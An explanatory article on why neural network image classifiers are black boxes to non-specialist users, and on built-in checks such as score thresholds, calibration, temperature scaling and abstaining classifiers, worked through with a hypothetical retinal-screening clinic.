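# Neural network classifiers in the hands of non-specialists: the black-box problem and the case for built-in checks

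## Classifiers, their users and what makes them black boxes

A neural network classifier is a program that assigns each input, most often a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes, such as diseased or healthy, weapon or no weapon, and edible or poisonous mushroom. Most image classifiers today are deep neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple numerical units. Their behaviour comes from training on examples, not from rules written by hand. Their users include police forces, who run them on faces, and foragers, who run them on mushrooms. The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 1,614 AI-based medical devices in its database by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026).

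The people who act on a classifier's answers mostly have no training in machine learning, and they usually cannot find out why it gave a particular answer. Some engineers conclude that a classifier should have a built-in check, a mechanism that judges case by case whether to rely on its answer. Others would solve the problem differently, or doubt that it is the right problem. Much of the disagreement depends on who the user is and what people mean by "black box".

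### From labelled photographs to a verdict

Screening for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, was one of the first medical uses of these programs. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* describes a network that Gulshan and colleagues at Google reported in 2016, trained on more than 128,000 retinal photographs that ophthalmologists had graded. In 2018 the FDA cleared IDx-DR, the first AI device to detect the disease without a doctor reading the image.

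Developers make such classifiers in much the same way, and Hyatt and Lee (2019) describe the standard procedure in *Requirements for Developing Robust Neural Networks*. Developers collect many examples of each class and label each example with its class. They split the collection into training, validation and test sets, and choose an architecture (the number and arrangement of the layers). Then they feed the training images through the network repeatedly, each time adjusting its weights (the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on the next) so that it classifies more of the images correctly. After each round they measure accuracy on the validation set. When accuracy stops rising, they stop training or, if it is still too low, change the architecture and start over. Finally, they run the best version on the test set, which they have not used until then, and report the result.

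In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with 88,702 photographs from a Californian screening programme. An automatic filter for image quality left 45,923, from 28,984 people. Each photograph had a grade from 0 (no retinopathy) to 4, and the team merged grades 1 to 4 into one class, "disease". They used 75% of the images for training, 10% for validation and 15% for testing, and kept all of a person's photographs in the same portion. Otherwise the network could have been trained on a patient's left eye and tested on the right, which would inflate its measured accuracy. They built a network of their own design and, for comparison, trained a standard black-box network, ResNet-50, which classified 91.4% of the test images correctly.

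That single accuracy figure combines two different abilities. ResNet-50 flagged 76.5% of the diseased eyes (its sensitivity) and cleared 96.7% of the healthy ones (its specificity). Nearly three quarters of the images showed healthy eyes, which raised the overall figure. Hyatt and Lee object more broadly that developers base every major decision on one number, validation accuracy, so nothing in the process favours a network that behaves sensibly on inputs missing from the validation set.

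The network's last layer produces one raw number per class. A function called softmax turns these into scores between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. The score of class $i$ is $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $z_i$ is the raw number for that class. If the raw numbers are 2 for "disease" and 0 for "healthy", the scores are 0.88 and 0.12, and the program reports disease. A network can give a wrong answer a high score, as Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, so 0.88 does not necessarily mean "88% sure".

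Because the scores must sum to 1 over the listed classes, they cannot express "none of these". A two-class retinal network given a photograph of a thumb will divide the whole score between healthy and diseased, unless something else stops the image first. Digital Diagnostics, the maker of IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore), addresses this partly through written instructions. In its *Indications for Use*, the company tells users to submit only images of the retina taken with one named camera model. A more likely problem in a clinic is an eye with glaucoma but no retinopathy. The software does not screen for glaucoma, so "negative" is the correct result for retinopathy, but a patient could easily take it to mean that the eye is healthy.

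### When new photographs differ from the old ones

A test set drawn from the same collection as the training set shows how well the classifier does on similar data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it receives in use. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* defines it formally as a change in the joint probability distribution of inputs and correct answers, which can happen when a hospital takes over a model from another site. A single input unlike the training data is called an out-of-distribution input.

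In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues sort unfamiliar inputs by what has changed. Familiar content may look different, as with fog on the road or a faulty sensor. A familiar class may have unusual members, as when a pedestrian detector trained on summer images is shown people in winter coats. Or the input may belong to no class on the network's list, such as a dog crossing the road when the list has no dogs. The network then cannot return a correct answer, however good its training was. They also caution that networks classify many unfamiliar inputs correctly and some ordinary ones incorrectly, which matters for the design of checks.

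Djoumessi and colleagues ran their networks, unchanged, on ten outside collections from countries as far apart as Finland and Paraguay. ResNet-50's accuracy ranged from 74% to 95%. The lowest figure comes from the Finnish collection and mostly reflects its high proportion of diseased eyes, which appear in 84 of 89 images. A classifier with the sensitivity and specificity that ResNet-50 had in its original tests would score about 78% on that mix. A change in the mix of patients is also a shift in the data, and can by itself lower accuracy by more than ten points, even if the classifier handles diseased and healthy eyes as well as before. Losses on outside data are common in any case. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review in which 81% of 86 radiology algorithms became less accurate on such data.

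### Three senses of "black box"

A black box is a system whose user can see the inputs and outputs but cannot see or understand how the inputs lead to the outputs. This can happen for at least three reasons, which call for different remedies.

Some classifiers are black boxes because their makers keep the description of the model, or at least of its training and testing, private. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) credits the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin with distinguishing models that are black boxes because they are too complex from those that are black boxes because they are proprietary. Rudin's example of the proprietary kind is software that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its documentation suggests that the model is simple enough to follow, but outsiders can't see it. Such secrecy is also common in medical devices. The 2025 review *Benefit-Risk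 Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers the public summaries of 691 devices. It found that 46.7% of the summaries gave no study design and 53.3% gave no sample size. For 88.6% of the devices, the makers had put no test data online.

Even if the maker of a classifier publishes everything, including the weights, users can hardly understand it any better. A network like ResNet-50 has more than twenty million weights. *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (Duede, 2022) points out that these models are fully transparent in a strictly mathematical sense, since anyone can look at the numbers that turn the input into the output, but that people cannot interpret those numbers in terms of the thing the model is about. No weight stands for "small haemorrhage near the centre of the retina", for example. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019)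 notes that developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the data, but training sets the weights, which interact in ways that make it almost impossible to predict the effect of changing one.

In the last sense, a classifier is a black box because it lacks a specification, the written statement of what each part must do. Ordinary safety-critical software has one, and engineers test each part against it. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, a study of the safety standard for road vehicles, observe that in machine learning the training set replaces the specification, and a training set is necessarily incomplete. "Identify pedestrians" is a clear enough requirement at the top level, but nobody can write a complete specification of which arrangements of pixels are pedestrians. Partial rules are possible. For example, Salay and colleagues suggest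 discarding any "pedestrian" taller than nine feet.

Retinal screening has a similar gap. An international grading scale tells a trained grader what to look for, but it does not define a lesion in terms of pixels. When three ophthalmologists marked the lesions on 65 photographs for Djoumessi and colleagues, their markings differed enough for the team to call exhaustive marking a challenging task. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, still give the lack of specifications as the reason that safety analysis of learning-based perception systems is hard. Ferreira and colleagues list this lack separately from the "black-box nature" of the models, and one can argue that it is a different problem. It belongs here because, without a statement of correct behaviour for a given input, users have nothing to check a particular answer against.

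Secrecy affects the hospital that buys the classifier and the nurse who uses it, but not the maker. A regulator, or a buyer with enough bargaining power, can end it. The unreadable weights affect everyone, including the maker. Zednik remarks that developers, who have full access to the weights, are often the first to ask for explanations. The missing specification affects the maker most directly, because the maker's engineers would have tested the classifier against it. It also leaves the buyer with little to write into a contract beyond an error rate. The user cannot report a wrong verdict as a fault in the usual sense, because a classifier that is wrong on 8% of cases may be working as its maker said it would. A law that forced every maker to publish its model would therefore help buyers and regulators a good deal, but it would do almost nothing for a nurse who is seeing a patient.

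### Two kinds of non-specialist

Zednik, following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, treats opacity as relative to a person. A system is opaque to anyone who lacks the knowledge needed to explain what it does. By that standard, classifiers are opaque to nearly everyone who uses them at work, though some of these users are less helpless than others.

A radiologist or an ophthalmologist may know nothing about neural networks and still be able to look at an image and judge whether an organ is diseased. Duede argues that the opacity of a process stops mattering when people can verify its output independently. Specialists can do this only some of the time. In a study by Djoumessi and colleagues, six ophthalmologists working without help judged only 61% of the photographs correctly. The set was chosen to be hard, and designed so that the team's own network would be right 75% of the time. Hyatt and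 Lee note that experts also tend to defer to predictions that look authoritative. Knowing the field also doesn't give experts the skill to appraise the tool, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* observes that clinicians seldom have to show that they can interpret a model's validation statistics.

The other kind of user knows neither the technology nor the field. IDx-DR was built for such users. The American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018) reported that it was meant to let primary care physicians and other health providers screen diabetic adults without an eye specialist looking at the scans. They upload the photographs and, if the images are good enough, are told either to refer the patient to an eye care professional or to rescreen in twelve months. Patients with a screening app are in the same position, as are foragers who use an app because they cannot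 reliably recognise a death cap.

In a hypothetical case, a clinic nurse photographs 1,000 eyes, and a classifier labels each one "refer" or "no need to refer". It gets 920 right and 80 wrong, close to the accuracy that ResNet-50 had on its test images. Some of the 80 are people with disease whom the nurse will send home, and the rest are healthy people who will see a specialist unnecessarily. Nothing on the screen shows which verdicts are wrong. The nurse may know that the classifier is right 92% of the time, but that figure gives no reason to doubt one verdict more than another. The only consistent policies are to accept all 1,000 verdicts, errors included, or to send all 1,000 patients to an ophthalmologist, which would make the classifier unnecessary.

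If a check flags 50 of the 80 errors, all 50 flags help the nurse, who would have caught none of the errors alone. An ophthalmologist might have noticed 40 of the 80 unaided. If the check flags those 40 and the other 40 at the same rate, only 25 of its flags mark errors the ophthalmologist would have missed, so it is half as useful as it is to the nurse. False alarms, which are warnings on correct verdicts, are also more of a problem for the nurse. An ophthalmologist can often look again and dismiss one in a few seconds, but the nurse has no way to dismiss it and must send the patient on. A check therefore can help most where its mistakes do the most harm, so its error rates matter much more in the nurse's clinic than in a specialist's office.

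There are four main proposals for what to do about the 80. The first is to require that a classifier come with a built-in check that marks the verdicts most likely to be wrong. Advocates of interpretable models would instead replace the black box, at least where the stakes are high, with a model whose workings a person can follow. A third group would rely on testing before release, arguing that a device can be shown to be reliable without understanding how it works. Finally, many safety engineers would accept that the classifier will sometimes fail and protect against those failures with independent sensors, limits on where it may operate and a safe fallback.

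## The argument for checks built into the classifier

The case for a built-in check starts from errors that nobody notices. Engineers and medical researchers put it in different words, but the steps are much the same:

1. Every classifier makes some errors.
2. To the user, a wrong answer looks just like a right one.
3. The user cannot inspect the reasoning behind the answer.
4. In safety-critical work, the harm comes from errors that go undetected, because people act on them.
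5. Therefore the product itself must signal which of its answers are doubtful.

In *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021) point out that training depends heavily on chance, so a deep network will almost never reach 100% accuracy, even on its training examples.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) had already warned, in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, that classifiers "often fail silently", returning a wrong class with a high softmax score. Xiao and colleagues measured this on a standard network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They found that 63% of its wrong answers had a score above 0.8, so a user who accepted every answer above that threshold would accept most of the errors.

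A built-in check can work only if wrong answers differ from right ones in some way that a program can measure, even though the user can't see it. Hendrycks and Gimpel found such a difference in the softmax scores, which tend to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones, although many wrong answers still score high. Later researchers looked for stronger signals in the input or inside the network.

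### A warning to buyers

Hyatt and Lee, of the US Army Research Laboratory, wrote their 2019 paper partly for non-technical policymakers and for officials who buy, use or regulate neural networks. They believe that many failures are preventable, and they blame researchers for treating robustness (sensible behaviour on unusual inputs) as a separate speciality, companies for neglecting it when they develop and market their products, and users for knowing little about the risks.

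Hyatt and Lee's main example is the face recognition software that police departments use. Developers often train it on collections with too few women and people of colour. The validation photographs have the same gap, so a high validation accuracy hides the problem. They cite tests from 2018 in which, on some measures, commercial programs did up to ten times worse on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men. They add that such a program should not be highly confident about a picture that does not show a face.

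That last demand is close to a call for a built-in check, but the paper's remedies apply mostly before release. Hyatt and Lee propose that developers set robustness standards in advance, test the finished network against them and, if it fails, change the architecture and train again. The tests would cover confidence on out-of-distribution inputs, how well a person can follow the network's decisions, and resistance to adversarial attacks, which are tiny deliberate changes to an input that cause a misclassification. Hyatt and Lee would also extend automated machine learning, in which one program designs networks for a given task, to optimise for these qualities as well as accuracy. In the long run they want a theory from which engineers could derive the right network for a problem.

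Only the robustness standards were feasible with the tools of 2019. Hyatt and Lee expected these standards to cause "sticker shock", because a robust network has to encode more information than one that only does well on the validation set, and so costs more to train. They did not expect companies to extend automated design without incentives or a legal duty, and they called for industry-wide standards.

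A network that met such standards would give lower scores to unfamiliar photographs. A nurse would benefit only if a low score then triggered a warning on the screen. Hyatt and Lee explain well why the market does not supply robust classifiers, but they do not say how to design the warning.

### Treating a network like other software

Software engineers already monitor the programmed components of a system while it runs. Xiao and colleagues argue that when a wrong decision could have serious consequences, an application should monitor its learned components too, checking each output of the network and raising an alarm when confidence is low. Their tool, SelfChecker, compares the network's final answer with answers inferred from its inner layers.

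An engineer can check the program in a drug pump against a rule, such as a maximum dose per hour, but nobody can write a rule of that kind for a retinal photograph, because the classifier has no specification. Xiao and colleagues say that the main challenge is to find some other source of information to check against. SelfChecker uses the patterns that the training images produced in each layer, and it relies on new images coming from a similar distribution. Its alarms are statistical estimates, so it can miss errors or raise false alarms. The alarms are least reliable under distribution shift, when the classifier is also likely to make more errors.

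Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) argue in *Second opinion needed* that, just as a doctor asks a colleague about an unusual case, a medical model should be able to return "I don't know" so that someone can seek more expertise or more data. They noted that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no way to abstain. *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology* (2026) observes that most current medical models still cannot abstain. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* (2026) finds that most modern systems return a class or a probability with no information about how reliable it is.

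### Turning wrong answers into withheld ones

The most developed version of the argument is in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, 2024), which borrows a distinction from the engineering of critical systems. A component has a content failure when it delivers something wrong, and an omission failure when it delivers nothing. Engineers generally prefer omissions because the rest of the system can detect a missing answer and react. In traditional railway systems, for example, components exchange messages in regular cycles. If one sends nothing for many cycles, the system treats it as faulty and can move to a safe state.

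An ordinary classifier always returns a class, so all its failures are content failures. A fail-controlled classifier adds a check that withholds the answers most likely to be wrong, which turns some content failures into omissions. The check does not correct the withheld answers, so a person or another system has to handle those cases. In *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026) consider the pursuit of a perfectly correct classifier a waste of time and resources. They argue that a component can deserve trust without always being right, because people rely on surgeons and pilots who sometimes make mistakes.

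To measure what such a check achieves, the group starts from the classifier's accuracy without the check, $\alpha$, and its error rate, $\varepsilon = 1 - \alpha$. The check withholds a share $\varphi$ of all answers, made up of wrong answers, $\varphi_m$, and correct ones, $\varphi_c$. This leaves correct answers on a share $\alpha_w = \alpha - \varphi_c$ of all inputs and wrong answers on a share $\varepsilon_w = \varepsilon - \varphi_m$.

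Suppose the clinic nurse's classifier, which classifies 920 of 1,000 eyes correctly, is given a check that withholds 150 of the results, 50 of which are wrong.

| | Verdict correct | Verdict wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given to the nurse | 820 | 30 | 850 |
| Withheld | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The error rate among the verdicts that reach the nurse falls from 8% to 30/850, or 3.5%. (The residual error $\varepsilon_w$ is 3% because it is the same 30 errors divided by all 1,000 eyes.) But the check also withholds 100 correct verdicts, so the share of patients who get a correct verdict from the machine drops from 92% to 82%.

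Zoppi and colleagues summarise the trade-off in two ratios. The "ε drop", $\varphi_m / \varepsilon$, is the share of errors that the check catches, here 50 of 80, or 62.5%. The "φm ratio", $\varphi_m / \varphi$, is the share of withheld verdicts that were wrong, here one third. Either ratio can mislead by itself. A check that withheld all 1,000 verdicts would catch every error, and one that withheld a single wrong verdict would have a perfect φm ratio but leave 79 errors in place. Withholding 150 verdicts at random would catch about 12 errors, compared with the check's 50, and the error rate among the rest would stay at 8%.

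In the group's tests, the number of correct answers withheld to reduce errors varied widely. With data on computer network intrusions, one check cut a classifier's errors from 12.3% of inputs to 2.3%, but it withheld 24% of the answers, and more than half of those were correct. With data on leaks in a control system, another check cut errors from 12.6% to 0.1%, and over 99% of the answers it withheld were wrong.

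### What the user's expertise and the error rate change

An ophthalmologist can often judge the retina independently and so recognise some of the classifier's errors, which makes its hidden reasoning matter less. How much this weakens the argument for built-in checks depends on which errors the classifier makes. A specialist who looks at the picture hardly needs a check if the classifier misses large, obvious haemorrhages, but if it misses the same faint lesions that specialists overlook, the check is nearly as useful to them as to the nurse. Hyatt and Lee go further and deny that a human in the loop is a solution at all.

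The value of a check depends on how often the classifier errs, so the fact that every classifier errs is not enough to justify one. The nurse's check withholds 100 of 920 correct verdicts, or 11%. If a better classifier made one error in 1,000 verdicts, a check of the same quality would withhold about 109 correct verdicts for a 62.5% chance of catching that error. This might still be worthwhile for a mushroom app, where one error can kill, but it would be hard to defend in a screening clinic. As classifiers improve, their checks have to improve too, or most of the warnings will be false alarms.

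Like undetected errors, withheld answers can do harm, through delay or lost service. In tests on vision-based aircraft landing, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) found that a significant rate of false alarms often offset substantial gains in safety.

Kompa and colleagues describe a standard way to weigh withheld answers against errors. A correct answer gets a penalty of 0, a wrong one gets 1, and a withheld one gets a value $c$ in between. Without the check, the nurse's 80 errors give a total penalty of 80. With it, the total is $30 + 150c$, which is lower only if $c$ is less than one third. For any check, the break-even value of $c$ is the φm ratio, $\varphi_m / \varphi$. A clinic should use the check only if it considers a withheld answer less harmful than that fraction of an error. A real clinic would need separate penalties for missed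 disease and for an unnecessary referral, since the first is usually much worse.

### What must be true of the fallback

The cost $c$ also has to include whatever goes wrong after the classifier abstains. *READY or Not* (2026), which is about AI agents in companies, notes that an abstention rate alone cannot show that a deployment is acceptable, because it leaves out what happens to the deferred cases.

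Suppose the clinic sends the 150 withheld photographs to a second reader. The classifier was right about 100 of them, so the check reduces the total number of errors only if the reader is right about more than 100. The withheld photographs are likely to be harder than average. A reader who matched the 61% accuracy of ophthalmologists on Djoumessi and colleagues' hard photographs would get about 59 of the 150 wrong. With the 30 errors that the check missed, the total would be about 89, compared with 80 without the check. An ophthalmologist who examines the patient in person has more information and should do better.

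*System Switch* (2026) reports a similar result for two AI models. Passing a trained model's least confident decisions to a weaker model worked better than passing on decisions at random, but it was never more accurate than using the trained model alone.

The value of withholding a verdict also depends on whether the fallback differs from what would have happened anyway. If the nurse sends every withheld case to an ophthalmologist, withholding a "refer" verdict changes nothing, and the check makes a difference only when the verdict is "no need to refer". If 30 of the 50 errors it catches are missed disease, it protects those 30 people, while the other 20 are healthy people who will see the specialist in either case. Withholding correct verdicts also does less harm, since any correct "refer" among the 100 withheld verdicts would have led to an appointment anyway. Using a second photograph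 or a remote grader as the fallback could spare some of the healthy patients the trip.

The fallback must also be available in time. Zoppi and colleagues give the example of a car that cannot identify a road sign. It can consult GPS data or alert the driver if enough road remains to brake or steer. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its designers have to provide a way to keep flying without the classifier's answer.

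A clinic has more time but a limited number of appointments, and the number of withheld cases will not stay at 150 per 1,000. The expanded *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) tested a check on three image collections, using only unfamiliar images, and the check withheld between 83% and 99% of them. It was right to withhold these images, but a clinic that changed its camera could have to send most of a day's patients to the ophthalmologist.

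Finally, whoever takes over must not treat a missing prediction as a sign that nothing is wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied clinicians who received no prediction when the model was likely to mislead them. Withholding these predictions reduced the harm from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice against one's own evidence, but clinicians missed disease more often (false negatives).

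## Checks that use the classifier's own output

The easiest warnings to add are those based on the scores that a classifier already produces. A check that uses only these scores needs no change to the network, so a hospital or another company can add it to a finished product if the product displays the scores. But the scores come from the same weights as the classification, so whatever leads the network to the wrong class may also give that class a high score.

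### A threshold on the top score

The simplest check is to withhold a verdict when the highest softmax score falls below a threshold. With two classes, the top score depends only on the gap $d$ between the network's two raw outputs and equals $1/(1 + e^{-d})$. A gap of 1 gives a score of 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute many high scores on wrong answers to the exponential function, which grows so fast that a moderate gap brings the score close to 1.

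In one set of tests, the average score for wrong answers was 80% from a classifier for ten kinds of object and 86% from a classifier for handwritten digits. Given random noise, the digit classifier returned digits with an average score of 91%. A check that flagged only scores below 70% would have missed 75% of the errors that Xiao and colleagues counted.

Hendrycks and Gimpel still proposed the top score as the baseline for other checks to beat, because it ranks answers well. A randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time for the objects and 97% of the time for the digits. A threshold check needs only this ranking. The maker can try several thresholds on labelled photographs and keep one that catches enough errors, whether that is 0.7 or 0.97. Problems arise when a nurse reads the score as a probability, or when someone picks a threshold of 0.8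 because it sounds safe.

### What a score of 0.88 is worth

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that 80% of the verdicts with a score of 0.8 are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this condition as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p,$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the verdict, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the top score. To measure how far a classifier departs from it, they sort the verdicts into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin.

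Suppose that 600 of the nurse's 1,000 verdicts have an average score of 0.99 and that 582 of them (97%) are right. The other 400 have an average score of 0.93, and 338 of them (84.5%) are right. The gaps between average score and accuracy are 2 and 8.5 percentage points, so the calibration error is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 8.5 = 4.6$ points.

Guo and colleagues typically found average gaps of 4% to 10% between a network's confidence and its accuracy. The gap reached 16.5% for a 110-layer network that sorted photographs into 100 classes. A five-layer network of a 1990s design had a gap of only 4.9% on the same photographs, though it classified fewer of them correctly.

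Part of the explanation is how networks are trained. For each training image, the loss (which training reduces) is minus the logarithm of the correct class's score. A score of 0.88 gives a loss of 0.13 and a score of 0.99 gives 0.01, so training keeps raising the score long after the network classifies the image correctly. A large network can reach high scores on almost all its training images, and its scores on new images are then too high. In one run, the later stages of training cut the share of wrong answers on test images from 29% to 27%, while the loss on those images rose. Developers who select networks by accuracy alone, as Hyatt and Lee complain they do, may therefore get less trustworthy scores.

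Newer networks do not all follow this pattern. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 image models and found that the most recent were among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions, the small sliding filters on which ResNet and similar networks rely. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three newer models gave confidence scores that were too low. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of everyday photographs correctly but had a calibration error of 9.4%.

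On four medical collections, however, convolutional networks of any generation were better calibrated than transformers, the main alternative design. A clinic therefore cannot tell from a network's age or accuracy whether its scores are too high or too low. Someone has to measure the network's calibration on photographs like the clinic's own.

### Scores far from the training data

There is a mathematical reason to distrust high scores on inputs unlike the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) analyzes networks built from ReLUs, a common type of unit that turns negative inputs into zero and passes positive ones on unchanged. Such a network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its raw output numbers are linear functions of the input.

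If someone multiplies all the pixel values of an image $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, the input eventually stays within a single region, where the gaps between the raw numbers grow roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. For almost every $x$, the score of some class therefore approaches 1. If a gap of 2 grows tenfold, the score rises from 0.88 to 0.999999998. Dividing the raw numbers by a constant only delays the rise.

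The theorem concerns inputs of unlimited size, so it does not apply directly to photographs, whose pixel values have a maximum. But Hein and colleagues also measured scores on real images. A network trained on ten kinds of object gave photographs of house numbers an average score of 80%, compared with 95% for test images of the ten objects. They then added noise images to the training and required the network to give all classes equal scores on them. The average for house numbers fell to 26% with no loss of accuracy on the objects, but the average for photographs of other kinds of object stayed at 76%. A retinal photograph from an unfamiliar camera resembles the training images much more than a house number resembles a dog, so this kind of training might do little to lower its score.

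### Correcting the scores with a temperature

The most popular way to calibrate a finished network is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw numbers by one constant $T$ before applying softmax:

$$\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A $T$ above 1 makes the scores more similar, and a $T$ below 1 makes them differ more. The class with the largest raw number still gets the highest score, so the verdicts do not change.

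To choose $T$, the maker runs the network on labelled images not used in training and picks the value that gives the lowest average loss. Suppose that 100 such photographs all produce the raw numbers 2 and 0, and therefore a top score of 0.88, but the network is right about only 73 of them. The average loss is 0.67. With $T = 2$, the raw numbers become 1 and 0, the top score becomes 0.73, which equals the accuracy, and the average loss falls to 0.58, the lowest that any $T$ can achieve.

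Real photographs produce many different gaps, and a single $T$ can correct them only on average. Even so, it reduced the error from 16.5% to 1.3% in Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network and from 9.4% to 1.6% in Hekler and colleagues' test of ConvNeXt. The benchmark *CalArena* (2026) covers dozens of other corrections.

The correction can be made without the raw numbers. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that it is enough to raise each score to the power $1/T$ and divide each result by their sum. For scores of 0.88 and 0.12 and $T = 2$, the square roots are 0.94 and 0.35, and $0.94/(0.94 + 0.35) = 0.73$, as before. A hospital that sees only the scores of all the classes could therefore recalibrate a bought classifier on its own patients.

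Fitting $T$ would need enough labelled photographs, because if the classifier makes no mistakes on them, the best-fitting $T$ is zero, which turns every top score into 1. A classifier that is right 92% of the time will classify 30 photographs in a row correctly about 8% of the time. Mattei and Loureiro mention one safeguard, which is to forbid any correction that raises the top scores, but that would also rule out the correction that ConvNeXt needed.

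Calibration changes what the scores mean, but it does not necessarily help a check find errors. With two classes, temperature scaling leaves the ranking of the photographs unchanged, so a check that withholds the 150 lowest-scoring verdicts will still withhold the same 150 and catch the same errors. A classifier that gave every verdict a score of 0.92 and was right 92% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help the nurse decide which verdicts to doubt.

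Calibration also depends on the labels. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that the usual methods assume a single correct label for each case. If two of three ophthalmologists see disease in a photograph and the label records only the majority view, these methods treat the disputed case as certain. The paper instead fits the scores to the spread of expert opinion.

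A temperature fitted to old photographs can also worsen calibration on new ones. Hekler and colleagues tested a new network called EVA on artificially distorted images. At the two strongest levels of distortion, temperature scaling raised EVA's calibration error by 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points. EVA's scores had been too low on ordinary images, which partly offset its loss of accuracy on distorted ones. Temperature scaling removed this offset by raising the scores.

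### The cost of an error and the cost of a referral

With calibrated scores, a clinic can calculate the threshold for withholding a verdict. The engineer C. K. Chow set out the rule in 1970. Let an error cost $C_e$ and a referral cost $C_r$, and let $p$ be the probability that the verdict is right. Giving the verdict costs $(1-p)\,C_e$ on average, while withholding it costs $C_r$ whatever the truth is. The clinic should give the verdict only if

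$$(1-p)\,C_e < C_r, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_e}.$$

The rule fails if the scores are badly calibrated. If a referral does one fifth as much harm as an error, the threshold is 0.8, and a verdict with an uncorrected score of 0.88 would pass. But if such verdicts are right only 73% of the time, giving one does on average 0.27 times as much harm as an error, compared with 0.2 for a referral.

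In this form, the rule also assumes that all errors are equally serious, which is not true in the nurse's clinic. If withheld cases go to the ophthalmologist, the nurse can only refer the patient or send the patient home. Let $q$ be the probability of disease, $M$ the loss from missing it and $A$ the loss from an unnecessary appointment. The expected loss is $qM$ for sending the patient home and $(1-q)A$ for referring the patient, so the nurse should send the patient home only if $q < A/(A+M)$.

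If missing a disease is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary appointment, a patient should go without a referral only if the probability of disease is below 5%. In such a clinic, letting the classifier abstain amounts to setting a stricter standard for "no need to refer".

People may find it hard to agree on such costs. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of assigning a cost to an autopilot handing control back to the driver. They start instead from the error rate the user is willing to accept.

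### A guaranteed error rate

Geifman and El-Yaniv describe an abstaining classifier by its coverage, the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk, the error rate among those answers. The check that withheld 150 of the nurse's 1,000 verdicts had a coverage of 85% and a selective risk of 3.5%. A stricter threshold lowers the coverage and usually the risk. Their method searches for the loosest threshold that keeps the risk below a target with high probability.

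A classifier's error rate on a labelled sample can be lower than its true error rate by chance. For example, a classifier with a true error rate of 1% would classify 300 photographs without a mistake about 5% of the time. For each threshold it tries, the method therefore uses the binomial distribution to calculate an upper limit on the true error rate. If the limit is above the target, it tries a stricter threshold, and otherwise a looser one, halving the range each time. Each attempt adds another chance that the limit is too low, so the method divides the permitted probability of failure among the attempts (ten for 1,000 labelled cases).

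They tried this on a network that correctly classified 93.5% of photographs of ten kinds of object. They used about 5,000 labelled images to set the threshold, with a target error rate of 1% and a permitted failure probability of 0.1%. On about 5,000 other images, the network answered 79% and was wrong on 0.9% of those. With a target of 5%, it answered 96%. The guarantee applies to the average over all answered cases, and only if new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

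All these results use only the top score and ignore how the network divides the rest among the other classes. *DOCTOR* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2021) presents a check for cases where only the classifier's scores are available, designed partly for non-specialists. The check adds up the squares of all the scores, $g = \sum_i p_i^2$, and withholds the verdict if $(1-g)/g$ exceeds a threshold $\gamma$. Here $1-g$ is the probability that two labels drawn at random according to the scores would differ.

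Scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 give $g = 0.52$ and a ratio of 0.92, while scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give $g = 0.44$ and a ratio of 1.27. With $\gamma = 1$, DOCTOR withholds only the second verdict, although the top score is 0.6 in both cases.

With two classes, the top score determines $g$, so DOCTOR ranks photographs exactly as the top score does and would not improve the nurse's check. With ten classes, the gain was small. At settings that caught 95% of the errors, DOCTOR withheld 17.9% of the correct answers, compared with 18.2% for the top score. Granese and colleagues consider choosing $\gamma$ the main obstacle, because it requires extra labelled cases that can be too expensive to collect.

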